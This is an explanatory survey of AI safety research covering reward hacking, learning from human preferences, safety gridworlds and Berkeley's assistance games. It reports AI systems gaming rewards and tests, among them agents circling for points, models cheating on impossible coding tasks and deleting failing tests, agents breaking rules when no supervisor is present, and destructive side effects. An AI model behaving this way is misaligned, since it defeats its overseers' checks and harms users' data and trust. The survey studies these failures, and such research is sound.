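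If the training data has a standard deviation of 1 and the new setting has a standard deviation of 10, both centred on zero, the weight at x is 0.1 · exp(0.495x²). A training example at x = 4 then counts for about 2,750 times as much as one at zero, but examples that far out occur only about once in 16,000 draws. Most samples contain none and give a misleading answer, and when a sample does contain one, that example dominates the result. In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, the learned classifier's error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples when the training spread was 0.3 of the target spread, but it learned successfully when the ratio was 0.75.

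Very large weights are not always a problem. Shalizi gives the case of two normal distributions with the same spread and slightly different centres. The weights have no upper limit, but the variance is finite because the huge weights belong to inputs that almost never occur. He also points out that these calculations assume the weights are already known. Estimating them is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very hard for inputs as complicated as images.

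Amodei and colleagues also worried about safety because covariate shift is a strong assumption that nobody can test without labels from the new setting. For example, a dark puddle on a factory floor might always be oil and need a solvent, while the same puddle in an office is coffee. The right answer for the same input has changed, the weights can't correct for it, and nothing warns the user.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore looked at methods with weaker assumptions, several of them from econometrics. In unsupervised risk estimation, a program uses unlabelled data from the new setting to estimate only how often a model is wrong. This may be possible even when accurate predictions are hopeless, since the program then only has to report a high error rate. It still requires assumptions about the pattern of errors, for example that different sources of evidence fail independently.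 A more practical approach is to train on many different kinds of data and hope that the system copes with the next kind. One of the authors had found this helpful in speech recognition.

A system that detects a situation it can't handle reliably needs a way to respond. It can ask a person, or fall back on a cautious policy if there is no time to ask. A robot can also move closer to someone it can't hear properly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment in which researchers would train a leading speech recognition system on a standard set of recordings and make its confidence match its accuracy on noisy and accented speech, even where that accuracy was poor.

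### The paper's neighbours

Amodei and colleagues used "futurist community" to mean the academics and non-profits concerned with the long-term effects of AI, chiefly the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. They credited MIRI with studying some of the same issues, including wireheading, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and said that neither institute had done much on modern machine learning. They believed their own empirical work would be useful against a broad range of risks, "both short- and long-term".

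Engineers who study cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machinery, also worked in a related field. They had formally verified the collision avoidance system for American aircraft, the kind of proof Russell and his co-authors hoped for. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" praised the achievement but noted that such proofs are often not feasible for modern learning systems. Nobody can easily write down what a neural network should do with every possible image, let alone prove that it does so.

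"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems, with a line and some references for each. Amodei and his co-authors supported this research and expected it to overlap with their own, but left it outside the five problems. The division is partly a matter of convenience. For example, Google's photo program had labelled Black people as gorillas. Most people would regard this as a failure of fairness, but in the conversation with Baum, Amodei used it as an example of distributional shift, because the training data had consisted largely of white faces and the program had no way to detect that the input was unfamiliar.

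## Experiments that tested the paper's problems

In the year and a half after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind ran experiments on most of the problems it described. If Amodei and colleagues were right that the problems were ready for experiments, researchers should have been able to produce the failures in real learning systems, measure them and test remedies.

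### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes a clear case of reward hacking. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. Most people understand the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for completing the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

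The agent found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explained the result in terms of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives every position a value and the agent earns the change in value when it moves. Moving from a position worth 3 to one worth 5 earns 2, and moving back loses 2, so a full circle earns nothing in total (ignoring discounting). In CoastRunners, the targets gave points again each time they reappeared, so an agent could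 earn points indefinitely by circling.

OpenAI tested one agent in one game and did not compare training methods. But nobody had designed the test to make the agent fail, and the result surprised people who had been writing about this problem a few months earlier. The example is good evidence that badly chosen measures cause trouble. It is much weaker evidence that machines will tamper with their own rewards, because the agent did not need to understand where its points came from.

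Clark and Amodei suggested that the agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or that people could rate its behaviour. They thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. They also considered training an agent on many similar games so that it would learn a common-sense idea of what racing is for. But they cautioned that an agent used to games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as a minor matter where the stakes were higher.

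### Learning from human preferences

Researchers began testing scalable oversight almost immediately. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) reported the first tractable algorithm for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a setting Christiano had proposed in which an agent sees its reward only some of the time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind did without a written reward. They asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of an agent and trained the agent on their preferences.

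Three processes run at the same time:

- The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
- The program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared.
- The program trains a neural network, the reward model, to fit all the comparisons so far. This network supplies the predicted reward.

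Nobody tells the reward model how many points a clip is worth. It gives a number to each step, adds up the numbers over each clip to get R_A and R_B, and turns the totals into a prediction about the person's choice:

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose a simulated robot hops forward in clip A and falls over in clip B, and an early version of the reward model gives A a total reward of 1 and B a total of 2. The model then predicts that a person will prefer A with probability e/(e + e²), or about 27%. The person picks A. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice, here 1.31. Training reduces the error by raising the rewards for steps like those in A and lowering them for steps like those in B. If the totals become 2.5 and 0.5, the predicted probability rises to 88% and the error falls to 0.13. The prediction depends only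 on the difference between the totals, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% to about 84% and limits the effect of a careless answer.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents learned something on most of the seven Atari games tested, but in Q\*bert they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People needed three to five seconds per comparison, so a task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and they gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 in labour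 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing, so reducing the feedback further would have saved little.

The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of someone's time. It is not obvious how to write a reward function for a backflip, so this task was closer to the method's purpose than the benchmark tasks. However, they made the comparisons themselves, and the human-feedback results on the robot benchmarks come from a single run per task.

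Christiano and colleagues also tried having the program select which clips people would judge. They trained several reward models and showed people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

Christiano and colleagues reported that their method reduced the number of judgements an agent needs by a factor of roughly 1,000. The study did not make hard judgements easier, since it relied on easy ones, such as whether a robot had landed on its foot, which anyone can see in a few seconds. They described the method as a special case of Berkeley's cooperative game between a human and a robot, one in which the human can only state preferences.

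### Exploiting a frozen reward model

The reward model is only a measure of what people want, so an agent can exploit its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues tested what happened if people gave all their feedback at the beginning of training. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Here distributional shift affects the reward model rather than the agent. As the agent learns, it reaches situations that did not appear in the early clips, and the reward model's predictions there may be badly wrong.

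In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues examined this more closely on nine games. They first trained the agent to imitate an expert player and then trained it on preferences, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In most runs, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons instead of a person, so that the researchers could check the reward model against that score. They then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch.

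Agents trained with a frozen reward model did not play significantly better in any game, though a finished model should make learning easier. They played much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found behaviour that the model rated very highly, and the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. When feedback continued throughout training, the annotator could mark this kind of behaviour as bad once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped.

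The Atari experiments showed that freezing a reward model, one of the defences against tampering proposed in 2016, can make results much worse. They did not test whether freezing prevents tampering, because the agents could not tamper with anything.

Continued feedback also introduced errors. Some annotators who tried to encourage promising exploration instead created what Ibarz and colleagues called "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour.

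### Visible reward and hidden performance

Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to give safety research something like ImageNet, the shared image collection that had helped researchers measure progress in computer vision. For *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), they built a set of small environments on grids of at most ten squares by ten. An agent moves one square at a time, usually loses a point per step and often earns 50 points for reaching a goal.

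Each environment has a reward function that the agent receives and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues classed a problem as one of specification if the two functions differ and as one of robustness if they are the same.

In the side-effects environment, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent could still put it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the short route earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 of hidden performance, because of a 10-point penalty for the corner. The longer route earns 43 on both. An agent that sees only the reward therefore gains 2 points by taking a route that the designers consider 8 points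 worse.

Another environment is a simplified version of CoastRunners. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It can go round the track, or it can step on and off a single arrow. Either way it earns 3 points every two steps, or 50 points over 100 steps after the cost of moving, so racing earns no more visible reward than stepping back and forth. In a third environment, an agent has to water tomatoes and earns reward for each plant that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. This is a small version of the delusion box that Amodei and colleagues had recommended for experiments.

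Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. Both collected a lot of visible reward by pushing the box into the corner, stepping back and forth on an arrow and using the bucket. They also learned to cross a forbidden tile only in episodes without a supervisor to punish them.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tests distributional shift by training an agent to cross lava on a bridge, then moving the bridge one square. The algorithms Rainbow and A2C averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the new layout. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. In a test of safe exploration, a robot had to cross an island without entering the water, which would destroy it. Both algorithms learned to do this only after entering the water more than 100 times. The agents received their distance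 from the water at every step, but neither algorithm was equipped to use it.

Judging an agent by a function it cannot see is arguably unfair. Leike and colleagues accepted that this breaks the usual rules of reinforcement learning, but replied that real designers leave things out of their objectives and want an agent that follows the spirit of an instruction. The objection still limits what the specification results show. An algorithm that maximises visible reward will push the box into the corner if that gives it 2 more points, which was predictable without an experiment. The useful contribution was a score that other researchers could try to improve.

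The robustness results were more informative, because the agents failed even though avoiding the lava would have earned them more reward. Leike and colleagues argued that specification problems are more urgent, because an agent has an incentive to become more robust, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault.

The suite covered every problem in the 2016 paper except scalable oversight, which Leike and colleagues found too hard to express as a gridworld. They also chose the environments with very powerful future agents in mind, and compared the absent supervisor environment to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well only as long as it has to.

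### From Atari to language models

Learning from human preferences had by far the largest practical effect of all this work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), including Amodei and Christiano, applied it to GPT-2, a program that continues text by predicting the next word. People chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. After GPT-2 was tuned using 5,000 such choices, people preferred its descriptive passages to the original model's 86% of the time.

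Knowing what agents had done to reward models in Atari games, the team added a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's rating of text y written in response to x, π is the tuned model's probability of writing that text, and ρ is the original model's. If tuning makes a sentence 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the sentence loses 0.3 points. The penalty keeps the model's writing close to the kind of text on which the reward model's ratings are reliable. It has the same form as the penalty for side effects, but it measures change in the model's own behaviour instead of change in the world.

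Ziegler and colleagues had less success with summaries. After 60,000 choices by raters, their models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. People preferred these summaries to ones written by humans, but not to the article's first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some raters seem to have used it as a quick check for accuracy. If so, the models had learned to satisfy that shortcut. The raters' choices were also noisy. On summaries of online posts, they matched the researchers' choices 46% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

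Later experiments confirmed that a model can over-optimize a learned reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), summaries improved early in training, then got worse, until the reward model's ratings were anti-correlated with human preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this improvement and decline as the usual pattern with a fixed reward model.

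Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method on a commercial product, OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model. Finally, they trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues traced the technique directly to the work on simulated robots and Atari games. They also pointed out that it fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to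 human values in general.

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently. It attributed the chatbot's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough, and partly to over-optimisation. Like the targets in CoastRunners, length usually went with what people wanted but was easier to produce.

A company that sells a chatbot has good reason to use human feedback whatever it thinks about superintelligence. Amodei had said he wanted this kind of safety research. The method therefore replaced the older problem rather than only translating it into machine learning terms.

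### The five problems in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking now affects models that people use every day. Çağatan and Zhao, whose experiments are described below, mention the flattering behaviour of OpenAI's chat models in 2025 as an example that arose from human feedback. Models have many more opportunities to hack rewards in programming, because developers often reward them for passing automatic tests. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on coding problems that were impossible to solve, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the model's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). The model cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating, and earlier models had cheated more. These rates are probably much higher than those in ordinary work, because the problems had no honest solution.

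In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models the old gridworlds as text, without telling them the aim. In the boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one arrow tile, as A2C and Rainbow had done. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but GPT-5-mini earned only 9.4 points of visible reward, while a Qwen model that completed its laps earned 24.1. Confusion may therefore explain the result just as well as reward hacking does.

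Their results with the absent supervisor can also be read another way. The language models crossed the forbidden tile whether or not a supervisor was present, so they were not taking advantage of the supervisor's absence. The tile carries a 30-point punishment that the agent receives in only half of the episodes, so any agent that always crosses it will show a gap of about 15 between visible reward and hidden performance. GPT-5-mini's gap was 14.7, with scores of 28.1 and 13.4.

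The training experiments are stronger evidence. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller language models on the visible reward, that reward rose, but hidden performance did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. This happened in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, even when prompts encouraged exploration.

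Scalable oversight has become harder as models have taken on longer tasks. A person can compare two clips of a robot in a few seconds but may need hours to check a large change to a computer program. Developers therefore supervise models partly by reading the reasoning the models write as they work. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it wanted to preserve this monitoring but also needed auditing methods that do not depend on it.

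Side effects are also a practical problem, though they now involve files and accounts more often than physical objects such as vases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. According to the card's summary, the model made sweeping changes to make a small repair, deleted failing tests instead of fixing them, and entered placeholder data into what looked like live systems. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to do things such as lose data or make unauthorised transactions.

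Developers have made far less use of general penalties for side effects than of human feedback. They test for particular kinds of damage, but no major laboratory is publicly known to have trained a deployed language model with a penalty on its total impact. One likely reason is that a language model has already learned from human writing that people mind losing their data. The 2016 robot knew nothing about what people value, so its designers needed a general measure of change. When a language model deletes files anyway, the cause is usually something else, such as giving too much weight to finishing the task, and a measure of change might still help with that.

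Safe exploration became a separate research field, concerned mostly with robots and control systems. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Safety Gym, a later set of environments in which simulated robots have to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. Safe exploration methods have had little visible influence on how companies train language models. A language model explores mainly by writing text and running code, and a bad experiment does almost no harm if engineers have properly isolated the code. This follows the old advice to make mistakes in a simulator, and it depends on how good the isolation is. On the island gridworld, the models that Çağatan and Zhao tested reached nearly the maximum score without any training, probably because they could recognise water on a map and did not have to learn to avoid it by entering it.

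The evidence on distributional shift is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could often follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes in other languages, although both were very rare in its human-feedback data. This supports the 2016 suggestion that training on many kinds of data helps a system cope with new ones. But ChatGPT could fail to answer a question in one wording and answer it correctly in another. In the lava gridworld, where the maximum score was about 40, GPT-5-mini averaged −34 points and the best of the four models averaged −6.5. GPT-5-mini sometimes walked into the lava because it had misjudged which column the gap was in. Nobody had trained these models on the gap's original position, so the test probably measured how well they could read a map more than how well they adapted to a change.

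## Berkeley's cooperative game between human and robot

The agents in these experiments all maximised a quantity they were given, either a game score or a reward model fitted to people's choices. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley thought this setup was itself the problem. They wanted machines that pursue a person's real objective but start out uncertain what it is.

### The center and its funding

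CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) dates the launch of the center, usually known as CHAI, to 29 August, about two months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. Russell led the center. His co-investigators and collaborators were Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, and four computer scientists at Cornell and the University of Michigan.

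The Open Philanthropy Project recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, mainly to help establish AI safety as an academic field. It expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps build a career in it, and to give those already committed more time to work on it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning and AI. Another reason was Russell, who seemed to Open Philanthropy more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of.

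Russell estimated that the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant provided about $1.1 million a year, which was not enough on its own to cover even the first year's plans. He also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had already committed most of this money or soon would. Open Philanthropy made a cautious forecast for a grant of this size, giving a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers.

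### A fault in the standard model

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". People define an objective, and the machine looks for actions it expects to achieve it. He concludes that this model, for all its achievements, "is a mistake". It works for chess, where the rules define winning. But outside such artificial settings, he argues, people have very little chance of writing down an objective completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue a flawed objective more effectively.

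Russell traces the mistake to the definition of a person as intelligent to the extent that her actions achieve her objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines, so machines needed fixed objectives too. In the 1980s the field accepted that a machine is usually uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but researchers still assumed that its objective was perfectly known. That assumption fails for a program that recommends medical treatments, because patients and their families want different things.

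In slides for a conference in January 2017, Russell (2017) proposed three principles for a different kind of machine:

1. The robot's only objective is to realise human values as far as possible.
2. The robot is uncertain at first about what those values are.
3. Human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

He later wrote "preferences" instead of "values", meaning how a person would rank entire futures, including gambles between them. He also understood behaviour broadly, to include commands, requests and permissions, and even what people have made or left undone.

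Suppose a robot is 90% sure that its owner wants a pile of old papers thrown out, which would gain the owner 10 points. There is a 10% chance that the owner still needs the papers, in which case throwing them out would lose the owner 50 points. The expected value of throwing them out is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the robot can ask first and keep the papers if the owner needs them, and the interruption takes away 1 point, the expected value of asking is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the robot should ask.

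Uncertainty about the objective would make no difference if the robot could never learn more about it. The robot could simply maximise the average over the possibilities, which is how it arrived at 4. Russell argues that the average is no longer enough once a person can supply further evidence. The same reasoning underlies a theorem from his group about why an uncertain robot would let a person switch it off.

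In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) applied this to wireheading. His robot treats a press of its reward button as a human action that carries information about what the person likes. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would learn nothing about the person and so gain nothing. This works only if the robot correctly models who is pressing the button.

Russell changed the robot's objective but kept much of the early framing. His robot still maximises expected value, and he still argued that a capable machine with a fixed objective would try to stop people from interfering. The research does not depend on all of the older argument, because a household robot that asks before it throws papers away would be useful even to someone who thought superintelligence impossible.

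### What "provably" covers

Russell (2023) wrote in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* that it must be possible to prove that a system will work in a wide range of expected and unexpected situations, and that seeming to work is not enough. To show why testing alone might not be enough, the report described how researchers at the center had beaten a superhuman Go program with a silly strategy that no human player would fall for.

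The existing theorems cover much less than this. They apply to an ideal robot that finds the best strategy in a mathematical game. Russell reports a theorem that such a robot has "nonnegative value to humans" under certain assumptions about its prior, the probabilities it starts with. The intuition is that a robot that can always do nothing will act only when it expects the person to benefit.

The guarantee holds only on average. A robot that cannot ask about the papers will throw them out, and one owner in ten will lose something they needed. The guarantee also depends on the robot's prior being accurate. If 30% of owners need their papers, throwing them out is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, but a robot that assumes 10% still calculates 4.

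A prior can also leave out something people value. If the designers assign zero probability to people caring about vases, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the weight of the evidence and the result is still zero. The robot would have to attribute its owner's protests to something else. Russell's 2017 summary lists a version of this problem among the center's current topics: how much margin for safety a robot needs when it may be unaware of some things that matter to people.

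In a later talk, Russell summed up the off-switch argument as "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial". Like any verification theorem, it holds only if its assumptions are true. Designers no longer have to write the objective correctly, but they still need a suitable prior and a suitable account of how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

### The limits of watching people

With inverse reinforcement learning, a robot can infer a person's reward function by watching them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the robot adopted that function as its own after watching people in the morning, it would want coffee for itself. An easy fix is to make the robot's objective always to maximise the person's reward, so that what it learns changes only its estimate of that reward.

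The assumption that the person acts as an expert alone in the room is harder to deal with. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats her behaviour as the most efficient way of getting what she wants, so it does not allow for her teaching the robot, or for the robot asking questions and practising. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and tell it what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate. The robot might ask what a button does, or make an undrinkable cup for practice.

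### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore described the problem as a game for two players, a human H and a robot R. They named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and researchers now usually call such games assistance games. A game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
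- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each parameter θ stands for one thing that the human might want, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward if she wants it.
- P₀ is the probability distribution from which chance draws the starting state and θ.
- γ is the discount factor.

Both players know P₀, but only the human observes θ. At each step they both see the state, choose their actions and see what the other has done. Both then get the same payoff, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The robot may base its choices on the states and actions it has seen, but not on the payoffs, which could reveal θ.

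The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone adding these as separate goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer must design incentives for an employee with her own desires. In their game, the players differ only in what they know. This assumes that engineers can build a robot with no other objective, and earlier writers on AI safety had worried largely about whether they could.

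Finding the best pair of strategies for two players with different information is usually extremely hard, and known methods may need time that grows doubly exponentially, as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ does. An assistance game is easier because the human has only one piece of private information, θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule with an action for every possible θ, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule to what she wants, and her action gives the coordinator evidence about θ.

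The coordinator is a single planner who acts without seeing the full state of the world. This makes its task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem for which researchers already had algorithms. The number of hidden states is |S| · |Θ|, so ten states of the world and five possible preferences give 50. Because the problem is a POMDP, an optimal robot needs only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, not the whole history of the game.

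### Paperclips and staples

A small example in the paper, probably a nod to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, shows why an expert should not simply do her best. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely before the game starts. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches her, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

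The robot will get no more evidence, so it should act on its average estimate of θ, here called m. It can expect 90m from making paperclips, 90(1 − m) from making staples and 50 from making both. Making both is best if m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. When the robot sees two staples, it learns that θ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

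Now suppose that the human thinks about how the robot will respond. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 1 + 50 = 51 whatever her preference, because a paperclip and a staple together are always worth 1. Two staples lead to 90 more staples and a total of 92(1 − θ), and two paperclips lead to a total of 92θ. She should make one of each if

51 ≥ 92(1 − θ) and 51 ≥ 92θ.

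The two conditions give 41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92, so she should make one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot has no reason to change its response. If it sees one of each, it estimates θ at 0.5 and expects 50 from making both kinds, against 45 from making only one. If it sees two staples, it estimates θ at about 0.22 and expects about 70 from making 90 more.

At θ = 0.48 the human likes staples slightly better, and her two choices compare like this:

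| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.04 | 90 staples | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot's work becomes worth 3.20 more, for a net gain of 3.16, or nearly 7%. Averaged over all possible preferences, the gain is only about 0.27 on a total of 69, because someone with a strong preference makes the same choice in both cases. The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always best, but it gives no reason to think that they are usually much worse than the alternative.

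Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. In the paper's example, an expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, and the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator trying to teach visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better on every measure after the teaching demonstrations. A program played the human, so these results concern how people ought to teach robots, not how they actually do.

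### Solving larger games

Turning the game into a POMDP made it easier in theory, but the coordinator still had far too many rules to consider. If the human has three possible actions and might want any of six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules that assign her an action for each recipe. The robot also has three actions, so the coordinator has 729 × 3 = 2,187 combinations to consider at every step.

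*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) introduced a way to avoid this. A Bellman update is the basic step in planning backwards from the end of a task. It calculates the value of acting now from the values of what could follow. At each step, the program already has a plan for how the robot would respond to anything the human might do, so it can calculate what a human who wants soup would do, and what one who wants a sandwich would do, without trying every rule. It then has to compare only the robot's three actions, and the solution is still optimal.

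They tested this on a cooking game with two ingredients. With three possible recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

In one larger game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat and two breads) or a soup (one meat, one bread and two tomatoes), but she can't tell the robot which. In the optimal solution, the robot starts with the meat, which both recipes need. If the human wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, and the robot infers her choice because she would have reached for the tomatoes if she had wanted soup. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't make this inference. In games of this kind it failed to prepare the right meal up to half of the time, while the optimal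 pair always succeeded.

Malik and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the human always chooses the best action. Their method needs only some rule for how likely each action is, given how good it is, such as one that makes better actions more likely but not certain. When simulated humans tried to teach the robot, the pair prepared the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if the humans made mistakes. When the humans acted as if they were alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time if the humans were perfectly rational and 40% if they made mistakes. A pilot study that Malik and colleagues called "very preliminary" suggested that real people do teach when they work with a robot.

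### AssistanceZero

By 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds with at most about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), also at Berkeley, built a much larger assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The world is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block including air, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and lose one for a mistake.

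A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, the assistant placed most blocks wrongly, so it learned that building lost points and stopped building. Laidlaw and colleagues got slightly better results when they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant without a shared payoff might gain by preventing the human from building so it could place the blocks itself.

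Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the conditions for winning, but an assistant isn't given the house plan or the human's next action. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both, as well as to suggest actions and evaluate positions. It simulates an action, samples a likely human response, estimates the reward from its current prediction of the house plan, and repeats.

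Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants trained more like language models. One learned to predict what a human builder would do next, and the other was also fine-tuned to imitate an expert human assistant. In a thousand games for each of these two, they played alongside a simulated human, with these average results:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
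|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

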